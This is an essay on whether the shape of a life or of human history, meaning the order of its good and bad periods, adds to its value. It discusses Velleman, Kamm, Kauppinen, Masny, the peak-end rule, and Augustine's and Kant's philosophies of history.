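# The value of human history as a story

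## How the order of events can matter to the value of a life

Some philosophers think that the value of human history as a whole depends on more than how good each of its periods is. On their view, a history in which people slowly climb out of misery may be better than one in which they slide into it, even if both contain the same amount of happiness, knowledge and justice. Others reply that this confuses history with the stories people tell about it. The dispute draws on the older philosophy of history, in which Augustine, Hegel and Marx asked whether history has a direction. It also bears on newer questions, such as how bad human extinction would be and whether history would be worse if artificial intelligence directed it.

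The modern arguments begin with a single person's life. Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The obvious way to measure this is to add up the good times and subtract the bad ones. On the sum view, a life is worth exactly the total of what its periods are worth. Since the early 1980s, a number of philosophers have argued that this total leaves something out.

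### Two lives in opposite order

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, goes through setbacks in early adulthood, and arrives at success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a midlife full of disasters to a miserable old age. The retirement in the first life is exactly as good as the childhood in the second, and every other moment likewise has an equally good counterpart, so both lives contain the same total well-being. Velleman thinks most people would still say the first life is better.

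A life's shape is the order in which its good and bad periods come. Larry Temkin, whom Dorsey (2015) quotes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares two lives, each divided into five twenty-year periods. In the first, the person's level of well-being is 10, then 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the second, the same levels come in reverse order. Each life adds up to 250. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and it would be better than the rising life on the view that a life's value is the sum of its well-being.

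The preference for the rising life is common but not universal. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano compare an academic who makes a famous early contribution and never quite lives up to it with one who struggles in obscurity for decades and collects the honours late. They ask whether a preference for the second career is "hard to resist", given that the first academic enjoyed a stellar reputation for many years. Velleman does not need everyone to share the preference. He argues that it is at least reasonable, whereas the sum view rules it out in advance.

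A defender of the sum view may suspect that people who imagine the case don't keep the totals equal, because they assume without noticing that misery hurts more in old age or that success is sweeter in maturity. Velleman doubts this. He thinks that people asked for their reason would be more likely to say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, which is a remark about trends. He also appeals to how people read biographies. If a life's value were a sum, a happy childhood would be a permanent gain, and a wretched one would permanently lower the highest total the subject could reach, but he thinks nobody reads the early chapters that way. This second argument seems weaker than the first, since a defender of the sum view can agree that childhood counts in this way and point out that a life with fifteen good years can still be dreadful.

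### Why a life might not be a sum

The main argument is based on the difference between judging that someone is doing well just now and judging that someone had a good year or a good life. The first judgment concerns momentary well-being, which Velleman takes to depend only on the person's circumstances at the time. A hard youth does not become less hard because the young person's hopes come true thirty years later, though adulthood may make up for it.

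The value of a whole life is not fixed in this way. An election victory may end years of frustration, or it may be the last good thing before a collapse. Election night feels the same in both cases, but the victory plays a different part in each life, and on his account that part determines how much it contributes to the life's value. Narrative relations are links between events that change how much those events contribute to the value of the whole. Scoring each moment separately leaves out these links, so the sum of the scores will match the value of the life only by accident.

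In his best-known example, one person suffers a tragedy and learns something important from it. Another suffers the same tragedy, then reads the encyclopedia, and is just as well off at every moment. On the sum view, the two lives are equally good. A person whose friends urge her to learn from her tragedy could then sensibly answer that she would rather read a book, which sounds absurd.

The lesson is worth the same whether or not it came from the tragedy, because a means does not add its own value to the value of the end it serves. If it did, everyone ought to pursue their goals by the longest possible route, gaining extra value at each stage. According to Velleman, learning from the tragedy instead changes its meaning. For the encyclopedia reader, the tragedy still counts as a harm, which the reading offsets. For the first person, the tragedy has become part of how she progressed, and its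 harm to her life is "somehow cancelled". The word "somehow" marks a gap in the argument, since Velleman gives examples of relations that redeem an earlier evil but no general account of which relations do so or why.

He also compares two lives that each include ten equally bad years of marriage. In one, the couple divorce and the person finds happiness in a second marriage. In the other, she becomes happy with the same partner. He thinks the second life may well be better, because the bad years laid the foundation for the later happiness instead of being wasted. Someone might object that the second person simply got what she wanted. So he supposes that she also had, all along, an equally strong but idle wish to start afresh with somebody else. Each ending then satisfies one old desire and frustrates another, and he still prefers the one in which her efforts succeed.

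He goes further than claiming that order matters. Imagine two politicians who have the same hard years followed by the same good years. One finally wins office, and the other wins the lottery and retires. Their scores may be identical at every moment, but the first politician's struggles led to something, while the second's turned out to be unnecessary. If that difference matters, two lives with the same total and the same shape can differ in value. He also thinks that perhaps no amount of earlier happiness can make up for some turns for the worse, and he sees some wisdom in Solon, who in Herodotus's story refused to call King Croesus happy before knowing how his life would turn out.

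Velleman gives a more general reason, beyond the examples, for doubting that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. An accountant can say how well off someone is financially without asking about her health. But because the financial score leaves out her health, adding it to a health score won't give her overall well-being, since what the money does for her may depend on whether she is ill. Velleman holds that a score for a single moment similarly leaves out how that moment interacts with earlier and later ones. He still thinks well-being at a moment is real, because people have genuine interests both as beings living in the present and as beings with a past and a future.

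He assumes that a cow cannot conceive of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care about the order in which good and bad things happen to it. He infers that a cow's good and bad moments do not add up to anything, not even to zero, and that its life as a whole has no value for it. On his theory, a whole life can be good or bad for its subject only if the subject can care about it as a whole. Readers who think that a long happy life is better for a cow than a short one will resist this conclusion.

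### Rival explanations of the preference

Michael Slote, whose essay *Goods and Lives* began the current debate, had offered a simpler explanation. He compares two politicians who do equal good in the same office. One gains it late, after years out of power, and dies in office. The other gains it young and loses it for ever. Slote thinks most people would call the first more fortunate, and explains this by giving more weight to what happens late in life. His view is only roughly that later is better, because, as Adrian Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he discounts the successes and failures of extreme old age as well as those of youth, and treats mature adulthood as the part that matters most. He therefore rejects the principle of temporal neutrality, which Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls defended and which holds that the timing of a good makes no difference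 in itself to its worth.

Velleman tests this by first leaving out the story. He imagines a politician who does not know his own age, is told he will have ten successful years, and can choose whether they fall in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would probably not care much. He starts to care when he hears that the early decade would come before a sudden fall, while the later one would complete a slow rise. So timing alone does not seem to produce the preference.

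Frances Kamm locates the value in the pattern of events. She argues that a life that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad, even if both contain the same goods and evils. She accepts that this holds even if the events are unconnected. In a remark that Masny quotes in *The Shape of History*, she says an upward trend is preferable even when someone merely wins the lottery after a bad marriage. Joshua Glasgow defends the similar view that losing well-being is bad for a person, in addition to how bad it is to have less of it.

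Dorsey compares two weekends to argue against both Slote and Kamm. In the first, a man enjoys himself at a friend's house on Friday, drinks too much, is ill on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the second, he is already ill on Friday, recovers slightly on Saturday and has the good evening on Sunday. If later goods count for more, or if ascent is good in itself, the second weekend should be better, but that is hard to believe. Glasgow accepts that it is better. Slote might reply that a weekend is too short to contain different times of life, and Dorsey allows that his objection may not hold against Slote.

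That reply is not available in the other case. Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain. One machine raises the pleasure slightly twice a year, and the other lowers it. Both people get the same total pleasure, and nothing else ever happens to them. It is hard to see why it should matter which machine a person gets. These are whole lives with clear slopes, so a defender of Kamm has to say either that the slope matters here too or that it matters only when the goods are of a more interesting kind. The second answer gives up the claim that the pattern itself explains the difference in value.

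Dorsey concludes that the shape of a life is an imperfect sign of its value. Long-term projects often succeed in lives that rise, and that success makes those lives good. Jack McKeon managed baseball teams for decades and won the World Series in his seventies, while John Riggins reached his peak as an American football player at thirty-three and later became a sports broadcaster. McKeon's life presumably rose for longer, but that gives no reason to prefer it, because each life has the shape that suits its career.

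Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to supply the general account that Velleman did not. Stories are about agents who pursue goals, he argues, so an event matters to a life's story through its effect on the person's goals. He proposes a formula:

> narrative value of an event = its contribution to the person's goals × the value of those goals × the degree to which the person deserves success

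The first factor includes goals that the person adopts only later, so an early failure can be redeemed if it teaches someone to aim at something better. The second prevents a life spent successfully counting blades of grass from having much narrative value. The third concerns the exercise of a person's own abilities. A farmer who works day and night on her rice has more at stake in the harvest than one whose seed was scattered by ducks and whose field was fertilised by a neighbour's cows, both by chance. The narrative value of a whole life is the sum, over all its events, of the product of these three factors. Kauppinen admits that there is no procedure for putting numbers into the formula and offers it as a way of comparing options.

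On this theory, the rising politician's life seems better because people assume that his early struggles contributed to his later success and made it more deserved. A case that Elizabeth Harman suggested to Kauppinen is harder to explain. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another through a change from acceptance to exclusion. Neither man helps bring about the change, yet the first life seems preferable. Kauppinen suggests, in an answer he calls speculative, that the lives of people who identify with a group may gain or lose value depending on how the group's story goes. This would explain the case only if groups have stories that can go well or badly, which his account of individual agents falls well short of establishing.

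Kauppinen still treats a life's value as a sum. Dorsey takes no side, but argues that his explanation of why a life's shape matters is compatible with this view. Both rely on the idea that a moment's score can depend on what happens at other times. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the main individual award in American college football, is worth more to a player who has trained for it for years than it would be to someone who wandered into the ceremony and won it by chance. Once the scores reflect such facts, they can be added. Velleman rejects this because he thinks a moment's well-being depends on that moment alone. Dorsey replies that this method and Velleman's rank all lives in the same order and differ only in where they count the value that comes from links between moments. That seems right, so the real disagreement is with the sum view proper, which scores each period in isolation before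 adding and therefore gives no weight to the links between periods.

### Doubts about stories

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson (2004) rejects both the psychological claim that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as narratives and the ethical claim that doing so is essential to living well. As Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) explain, his argument rests on a contrast between Diachronic people, who think of the self they now experience as having existed in the past and continuing into the future, and Episodic people, who do not. *Spectator to One's Own Life*, a later reply, objects that Strawson's case depends heavily on his report of his own experience, and that a life without a sense of the self as lasting would lack the capacity for integrity.

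Even if Strawson is right, much of the theory still holds. A person who never thinks of her life as a story can still work for years at something and succeed, and Kauppinen says explicitly that his view is about how events are connected, not the stories people tell themselves. Strawson's objection is a slightly bigger problem for Velleman, who ties the value of a whole life to the ability to care about it, but Velleman requires only that a person have this ability, not that she use it.

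Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, challenges the importance of the narrative connections themselves. Her character Becca is a tailor who likes her job, has a happy marriage, tries one creative hobby after another and performs magic at her nephews' birthday parties. She turns down several chances to expand her business and does not regret it. Her life is good but makes a poor story. A defender of the narrative view could say that Becca's goal was to have fun and that she achieved it. Berg answers a similar point about an amateur bowler by arguing that if fun counts as a goal, the theory adds nothing to the ordinary view that pleasure is good. If it does not, the theory misses much of what is good in such lives. This damages the view that narrative is the main thing in a life. It does less harm to the modest claim that redeemed effort is one good among several, and Berg grants that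 some people are better off with a life built around a project.

Other philosophers defend the view that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts. Fred Feldman, who believes that a life is worth the pleasure in it minus the pain, suggests that people who prefer the rising life are tacitly assuming it contains extra pleasure from watching things improve, or are admiring a kind of beauty in it that doesn't benefit the person living it. Richard Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that no period of life inherently counts for less than another and that narrative factors matter only when they affect a person's experience.

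Hersch and Weltman, in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, try to explain the preference for lives that improve without supposing that a life's shape has any value. They take F. Scott Fitzgerald's Benjamin Button, who is born old and grows younger, and imagine a second Button who lives the same stages in the usual order. The two have the same total well-being, but one life rises and the other falls. At any point in life, it makes sense to want the rising path from then on, because better things lie ahead. It is also natural to prefer that the bad things are already over. Both preferences come from viewing the future and the past from inside a life. They argue that anyone who looks at both lives from outside has no reason to rank one above the other.

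They add a genie who offers to replace five bad years in a happy person's past with five good ones. Nobody would refuse in order to keep an upward slope, but this shows only that extra well-being outweighs shape, which Glasgow already concedes. The explanation from inside a life is more troubling for those who think shape matters, since it accounts for a good part of the intuition. It accounts less well for choices about somebody else's life as a whole. Kauppinen reports that he would still want the rising life for a person he cares about, even when he reminds himself that the totals are equal.

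### The same question about history

History, too, has good and bad periods in some order, and Masny separates three questions about that order. The first is what shape history has. Kant thought the human race had always been progressing and would continue to, while the Greek poet Hesiod described an earlier golden race that lived like gods. In a 2016 YouGov survey, 81% of people in France and 65% in the United States said the world was getting worse. The second question is what explains the shape. Augustine pointed to a divine plan, Hegel to a drive towards freedom, and Marx, on one reading, to technology. The third is whether the shape matters in itself, with everything else equal. A person could believe that the steam engine and vaccines have made life better and better for two centuries, and still hold that the order adds nothing to the value of the whole.

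Suppose two histories are equally long and each has three periods, worth 2, 5 and 8 in the first history and 8, 5 and 2 in the second. These numbers cover everything that makes a period good, including people's well-being and impersonal values, which make the world better without having to be good for any particular person. Masny's examples of impersonal values are equality, knowledge, beautiful art and the variety of living species. Both histories add up to 15, so on the sum view they are equally good.

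Many people nevertheless feel strongly that the first is better. Masny imagines a god choosing which of two such worlds to create, and reports the common intuition that the god should choose the rising one. Because the god stands outside both histories, a wish to have good things still to come cannot explain this intuition. The two histories can even contain exactly the same people, each equally well off in both, with only the dates changed. This makes the preference harder to explain than in the case of a single life, where Velleman could say that the rising life is better for the person who lives it. Anyone who prefers 2, 5, 8 to 8, 5, 2 has to explain how one history can be better than the other without being better for anyone in it.

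## The view that only the sum of good and bad counts

Defenders of the sum view answer that a rising history can't be better than a falling one with the same sum. Suppose one person lives in each period. In the rising history, Ada lives first with a well-being of 2, Ben second with 5 and Cleo last with 8. In the falling history, Cleo lives first, Ben second and Ada last, and each is exactly as well off as before. If a god had chosen the falling history, none of them would have grounds for complaint. Ada might wish for more than 2, but she would have the same well-being in the rising history.

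The sum view of history extends a familiar theory of individual lives, which Raibley calls "atomism" in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*. Atomists hold that how well someone is doing at a moment is more basic than how well a longer stretch of life goes. They also hold that nothing outside a moment affects its value, and that the order of moments doesn't affect the value of the whole. Fred Feldman builds his version from tiny units, such as Jones's being happy to degree +12 at noon on March 25, 2000. He defines these units so that their value doesn't depend on their surroundings. Adding Jones's unit to a world therefore always makes that world better for Jones by the same amount.

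If we add up the good and bad in everyone's lives, a year of happiness counts the same whether it falls in 1200 or 2200. This is a large part of the view's appeal, because it treats people equally whenever they live.

Philosophers don't have to accept that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than that sum, and he applied this to worlds as well as smaller things. So the fact that nobody is better off in the rising history doesn't settle whether that history is better.

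### When everyone is better off in the declining history

Masny, who thinks that improvement is typically better than decline, raises a harder case against his own position. In Decline+, the same people exist as in the improving history and each has more well-being, but things get worse over time. Suppose Cleo lives first with 9, Ben second with 6 and Ada last with 3. Each has 1 more than in the improving history, and the total is 18 instead of 15. Anyone who still prefers the improving history has to hold that its story is worth more than 3, which is more than Ada's entire well-being in that history.

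The figure also depends on how many people there are. With a million people in each period, the rising history's story would have to be worth more than 3 million. If the value of a good story stays fixed as the population grows, it is negligible in a history the size of ours. If it grows with the population, a better story could make up for billions of people being worse off.

Masny replies that Decline+ is troubling only for people who assume that well-being is all that matters. If equality and knowledge also make a history better, one history can be better overall even though everyone in it is worse off. He gives no exact way to weigh these values against well-being, but he thinks that failing to preserve something valuable is bad in proportion to its value. Decline+ is therefore the better history if it is much better for people and only slightly worse at preserving valuable parts of their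 culture, and the worse one if it is only slightly better for people and much worse at preserving culture.

This reply seems right, because anyone who accepts impersonal values at all has to accept that they can sometimes outweigh a gain for everybody. But it doesn't show that a rising order is itself one of those values, and Masny doesn't think it is. On his account, the damage comes from the failure to keep good things going, which is merely more common in histories that decline.

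A defender of the sum view could also refuse to add impersonal values to welfare. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* against theories on which humanity's existence has a value over and above the welfare of future people, because the two values inevitably conflict. The same worry applies to the value of humanity's story, and Decline+ is an example of such a conflict. Conflict alone is probably not a good reason to reject a value, since freedom and happiness conflict too. But Decline+ is uncomfortable because every person loses out for the sake of the story.

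### Creating a rise by making people worse off

We can also produce an upward trend in an ugly way, by making earlier people worse off. Suppose three people live one after another, each with a well-being of 5. If we lower the first person's to 3 and the second's to 4, the history rises, but two people are worse off, nobody is better off, and the total drops from 15 to 12.

Philosophers call a similar problem about equality the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making the well-off poorer improves the world in one respect, even if nobody else gains. Masny thinks the trouble is that hurting people is enough by itself to produce the supposed good, which goes beyond the usual trade-offs that everyone who believes in more than one value accepts.

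The objection is strongest against Kamm's view if someone extends that view from lives to history. If an upward pattern is good in itself, then 3, 4, 5 is better than 5, 5, 5 in one respect. A defender can say that 3, 4, 5 is still worse overall, because the pattern is worth less than the 3 units of well-being lost. This reply is harder to combine with a preference for 2, 5, 8 over 9, 6, 3, which requires the difference in pattern to be worth more than 3 units. The two can still be consistent, because a steep rise may be worth more than a gentle one, and a fall may be bad in itself.

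Slote's idea that later goods count for more does better here but has trouble with Decline+. If well-being counts double in the second period and triple in the third, 5, 5, 5 scores 30 and 3, 4, 5 scores only 26, so the harm lowers the score. But 2, 5, 8 scores 36 and 9, 6, 3 scores 30, so the rising history ranks higher even though everyone has less in it. A person's happiness would also matter more just because she was born later, which would be hard to justify to anyone born early.

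Masny argues that his own account escapes the levelling-down problem, because nobody can save a language or a tradition merely by making someone less happy. Views that emphasise narrative relations are less vulnerable to the problem than Kamm's, because lowering the first person to 3 doesn't teach the others anything and so need not improve the story. Still, triumph over hardship requires hardship, so people who value such triumphs in history would need to explain why a god shouldn't arrange some suffering to make them possible.

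### Why a rising history might only seem better

If the order adds nothing, it is odd that so many people prefer the rising history. One explanation is that they assume consequences that the example rules out. Browning and Veit (2022), in *The importance of end-of-life welfare*, which is mainly about farm animals, point out that the order of events can affect the amount of welfare in a life through anticipation and memory. The same could happen in a history. In the middle period of a rising history, people can look forward to a better life for their children, while in a falling one they may dread what is coming. But these feelings are part of their well-being, so the score of 5 already includes them, and a reader who counts them again will overrate the rising history.

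Readers may also imagine what happens after each history ends. A civilisation at 8 looks likely to carry on, while one at 2 looks close to collapse, so readers may compare these imagined futures instead of the finished histories.

These effects don't all favour improvement. Browning and Veit note that suffering near the end of a life leaves less time for painful memories. By the same reasoning, the memory of an early catastrophe could distress many more generations than the memory of a late one.

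One of Masny's cases gives the explanation some support. He imagines two histories that differ only in how much people enjoy their food. In one, fruit and vegetables start out bland and become delicious over the generations, and in the other the reverse happens. He judges the two equally good, even if the differences in pleasure are large. So when the wars, discoveries and institutions stay the same, at least some of the preference for improvement disappears. Masny concludes that order matters only when something besides pleasure is at stake, while a defender of the sum view will say that the institutions explained the preference all along.

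Another explanation is that people are bad at judging sequences. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies in which participants rated the quality of whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life higher when it ended suddenly than when it went on for some mildly pleasant years. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died in a car crash at 24. In the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect", named after the novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps, a terrible life seemed more desirable with some moderately bad years added. Both effects were weaker when the extra years came in the middle of the life.

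Participants also paid little attention to how long a life lasted. In his account of the research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman says that doubling a happy woman's life from 30 years to 60 made no difference to how desirable participants thought her life was.

Someone who agrees with Velleman would find it hard to use these results as evidence that ordinary people don't think a life is a sum. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, mention that five additional pleasant years made the life seem less pleasurable as well as less desirable. Five pleasant years can't reduce the total pleasure in a life, so if participants were judging the total, they got it wrong.

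Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule, according to which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants preferred a longer spell of painfully cold water to a shorter one, because the longer spell ended a little less painfully. Suppose someone judged histories in the same way, by averaging the best period and the last. The five histories would then score as follows, next to the plain sum and the version of Slote's view with double and triple weights:

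| History | Sum | Later periods count more | Average of best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 36 | 8 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 30 | 6 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 26 | 5 |

A person using this shortcut would prefer 2, 5, 8 to both of the falling histories, including the one in which everybody is better off. She would also rank 5, 5, 5 and 3, 4, 5 equally, because the shortcut ignores the two people who are worse off in the second. This is awkward for anyone who treats the preference for 2, 5, 8 over Decline+ as an insight, since a crude rule of thumb would produce the same preference.

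It is less clear how widely the peak-end rule applies. Mah and Bernstein ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, participants received a Mars bar, a lollipop or both, and rated how they felt about the gift on a seven-point scale. If the rule held, a Mars bar followed by a lollipop would be less satisfying than a Mars bar alone, because it ends on the less desirable sweet. The average ratings were 5.76 for the pair, 5.72 for the Mars bar alone and 4.53 for the lollipop alone, so adding the lollipop to the Mars bar made no real difference. Receiving two sweets is very different from living through the rise and fall of a civilisation, so this result is only a modest problem for the bias explanation.

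Some philosophers deny that caring about endings is a mistake. Browning and Veit describe a person in the last year of life who must choose between two drugs. One causes severe pain that gradually gives way to bliss, and the other starts with bliss and ends in pain. Most people would apparently choose the pain first, even with the total fixed so that anticipation makes no difference. That choice may be reasonable, but the person who takes the drug lives through both the pain and the relief, whereas in the two histories Ada has the bad period and Cleo has the good one. No one in these experiments was asked to rate a history, so the results give some reason to distrust the intuition about history but don't show that it is wrong.

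### The large dystopia

The sum view faces a different problem when histories vary in size. Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* discusses the utilitarian view that postponing extinction matters if it maximises net happiness, meaning all the happiness anyone ever enjoys minus all the unhappiness. It seems terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, yet a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia.

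Suppose that 10 billion people live in the utopia, each with a net happiness of 80, for a total of 800 billion. In the dystopia, a trillion people live under a tyranny. Their lives are only just worth living, with a net happiness of 1 each, for a total of 1,000 billion. If only the net sum matters, losing the dystopia would be worse than losing the utopia.

A defender of the sum view can reply that a history's score should include freedom and justice as well as happiness. Whether this works depends on how they enter the sum. If tyranny subtracts a fixed 300 billion from a history's score, the dystopia drops to 700 billion and the utopia scores higher, but another half a trillion people would put the dystopia ahead again. If tyranny instead takes 2 off the value of every life lived under it, each of those lives counts as −1, and a larger population no longer helps the dystopia. But the defender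 must then say that every additional person under the tyranny makes the world worse, even though each of them has a life worth living.

Another option is to take an average instead of a sum. The utopia then scores 80 and the dystopia 1. Averaging has well-known problems, since it implies that adding a happy person can make the world worse if everyone else is happier. But as Raibley points out in the case of single lives, order doesn't affect an average any more than it affects a sum. So someone can accept everything Clifton says about the dystopia and still think that 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 are equally good.

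Clifton also mentions the complaint that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. This is a serious objection to the utilitarian case against extinction, but it doesn't affect the comparison between those two histories, because the same people exist in both.

A concern for the shape of history may not help with the dystopia, either. The tyranny might become very slightly milder every century, so that its history steadily improves, while the utopia stays at the same high level throughout. Clifton considers another view, that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going, and concludes that it faces similar but more robust objections. For example, we have reason to make existing people rational, but not to create new rational people. Anyone who rejects the sum view because of the dystopia still has to say what the utopia has that the dystopia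 lacks. The most natural answers are freedom and justice, and a society can have both without its history having any particular shape.

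## The view that history has a goal

According to a teleological philosophy of history, history moves towards a goal that gives its parts their meaning. If this is true, the sum view misses something about a history that runs 2, 5, 8, which is that people in the earlier periods were working towards the last one, whether or not they knew it. The theory also differs from a simple preference for upward slopes. A history that runs 5, 2, 8 could be very good if the bad period in the middle was a war that led to lasting peace, while one that runs 2, 5, 8 could be poor if every improvement was a fluke.

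A person's goals can give her life a plot, as Kauppinen argues, but nobody chose goals for humanity, so a theory that history has a goal must find another source for it. The theory also has to name a protagonist, whose actions move the story forward, an author, who decides its course, and a beneficiary, for whom it goes well. In an ordinary successful life, one person can fill all three roles. In the theories of Augustine, Kant, Hegel and Marx, different parties tend to fill them, and in the secular versions most of the people who work toward the goal never enjoy the result.

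### God as the author

According to the encyclopedia entry *Philosophy of History*, Greek thinkers tended to see human events as repeating fixed patterns, while the Hebrew scriptures tell of a people moving from creation through exile towards a Messiah. Christianity extended the promise of salvation to everyone. This became a philosophical problem in 410, when the Visigoths sacked Rome less than a century after the empire's conversion. Pagans blamed Christianity, and Christians wondered why God was punishing Rome.

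*Divine Providence, History, and Progress in Augustine's City of God* (Maxfield, 2002) quotes a sermon from 404 in which Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, told his listeners to rejoice because prophecy was coming true before their eyes. Within about ten years he had changed his mind and no longer saw the fortunes of the Christian empire as the fulfilment of prophecy.

Augustine, in *The City of God*, divides history into ages that match the days of creation. The first two run from Adam to the Flood and from the Flood to Abraham. The next three end with David, the Babylonian captivity and the birth of Christ. Everyone since then has lived in the sixth age, whose length nobody can know. The seventh is a Sabbath in which the saved rest in God, and it is followed by an eighth day that never ends.

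Augustine's protagonists are two communities, which he defines in the chapter *Of the Nature of the Two Cities, the Earthly and the Heavenly* by what their members love. Those in the earthly city love themselves to the point of despising God, and those in the heavenly city love God to the point of despising themselves.

This plot works only if history happens once. Some ancient philosophers believed that time runs in cycles, so that Plato has taught the same pupils in the same school countless times before. Augustine objects that Christ died once, and that nobody can be truly happy if they are going to lose that happiness in the next cycle. The point about happiness doesn't depend on Christian belief, because if the misery always comes back, nothing anyone does can make a lasting difference.

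In Augustine's view, God is the author of this history, and nobody else can know the plan in advance. God gives earthly kingdoms to good and bad rulers alike, following an order of times that is hidden from us. He would not have created people whose wickedness he foresaw unless he also knew how to put them to good use. Augustine compares the result to a poem made more beautiful by its antitheses.

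The ending is certain, because God has promised it. The dead rise to share in it, so members of the heavenly city do not work only for their successors. They also remember what they went through, but without feeling it again, much as a doctor can know a disease without having had it. Without that memory they could not thank God for rescuing them. The wicked are punished forever for their part in the poem, and they gain nothing from the beauty of the contrast.

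Augustine's theory gives little support to people who think that history should get better in worldly terms. He says that being a king or a subject makes no difference to true happiness. He sees progress as a kind of education, in which God gradually taught humanity to want heavenly things instead of earthly ones. A history in which peace and prosperity rise (2, 5, 8) could lead to his ending, and so could one in which they fall (8, 5, 2).

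Later writers placed the goal within history. Giambattista Vico, in the early eighteenth century, still believed in providence but thought that it worked through laws of development and turned people's selfishness to higher ends. French Enlightenment thinkers expected emancipation rather than the salvation Augustine had expected, and they thought people could reach it by their own efforts. They gave up both God's promise, which had made Augustine's ending certain, and the resurrection, which had let the dead take part in it.

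### Capacities that take more than one lifetime

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), starts from population statistics. Marriages, and to some extent births and deaths, depend on free choices, yet their yearly totals in large countries show regular patterns. Kant suggests that history as a whole may also have a regular movement that its participants can't see. He doesn't expect to find it in people's intentions, because human beings neither follow instinct, as bees and beavers do, nor act on an agreed plan. So he looks for a purpose in nature. He offers only a clue, and leaves the full account to some future Kepler or Newton of history.

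Kant begins from the principle that all of a creature's natural capacities are bound to develop fully eventually, since a useless organ would make no sense in a purposeful nature. Reason is one of humanity's capacities, and it develops through trial, practice and instruction. No single person lives long enough to develop it fully, so Kant concludes that this can happen only in the species, over a possibly immense series of generations, each passing on what it has learned.

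The conclusion follows if nature has purposes, which is a large assumption. Part of the idea holds without it, since knowledge plainly builds up across generations. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) keeps that part and drops the older assumption that progress is more or less guaranteed.

Kant then claims that nature wills human beings to produce by their own reason everything that goes beyond their animal existence, and to have no happiness or perfection except what they have made for themselves in this way. His evidence is how little nature gave them to start with. The bull has horns, the lion has claws and the dog has fangs, but humans have only hands. They were to gain food, shelter, safety, amusement, insight and even goodness of heart entirely through their own work. For Kant, it is as if nature cared more about their rational self-esteem than about their well-being, and wanted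 them to have only themselves to thank.

On this view, the value of a history depends on how its goods came about as well as on how many it contains. Suppose two histories have the same science, just laws and happiness, but people achieved these things over thousands of years in one and found them ready-made in the other. Kant would have to say that only the people who did the work had fulfilled nature's purpose. Kauppinen's rice farmer, who has more at stake in a harvest she grew herself, illustrates the same idea on a smaller scale.

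Augustine thinks nearly the opposite, that the saved can enjoy their Sabbath only once they understand that their good works were God's rather than their own. So a person can believe that history has a goal without believing that humanity must reach it unaided. Kant needs a separate reason for the second belief, and his is that free and rational beings should be able to respect themselves for what they have become.

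Kant admits that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, putting up a building in which only the last will have the good fortune to live. He calls this strange and puzzling, but says it is unavoidable if each individual dies while the species is immortal. This explains why earlier generations can't live in the building, but not why they should be content with the arrangement.

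Kant does offer earlier generations something. He says nature's aim is for human beings to make themselves worthy of well-being, and people can presumably be worthy of a happiness they never get. But he also says that these generations worked on the building unintentionally, so they may not deserve much credit for it. Elsewhere he hopes that people can care about the result. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* quotes his advice that children should learn to rejoice at the world's progress even when it brings no advantage to them or their country. This may console a reader in 1784 who expects more progress, but not a medieval serf who had never heard of any.

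### Progress through quarrelling

Kant calls the mechanism behind history's progress "unsocial sociability". People want to live together, because they can develop their abilities only in society. They also want everything to go their own way, and they expect others to resist. This resistance stirs them to act. Ambition, greed and the desire for power drive each person to seek a rank among people "whom he cannot tolerate but from whom he cannot withdraw". In the process, people develop talents and taste, and a society they entered under pressure can slowly become a moral one. Without these unpleasant traits, he thinks, humans would have lived like Arcadian shepherds, as good-natured as their sheep, and their lives would have been worth little more than the sheep's.

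Kant compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light. But he thinks the competition needs limits, so humanity's greatest problem is to set up a just constitution that gives people as much freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others. People make exceptions for themselves, so they need a master to enforce the law. But the master must also be human, and will need a master too. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the crooked wood of humanity.

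The same thing happens between states. Wars, the cost of armies and exhaustion push them towards a league of nations, which they could have reached by reason at the start "with far less sad experience". Kant describes wars as attempts to find a stable arrangement, though only nature intends them that way. So the human species is the protagonist, but it is less clear who the author is. Kant says that people want concord, but that nature knows better and wills discord. It seems odd to give humanity all the credit for a result that it didn't intend and that nature pushed it into. Kant could answer that when a parent refuses to do a child's homework so that the child will learn, the child still does the learning. The comparison is imperfect, since the child usually knows what the homework is for.

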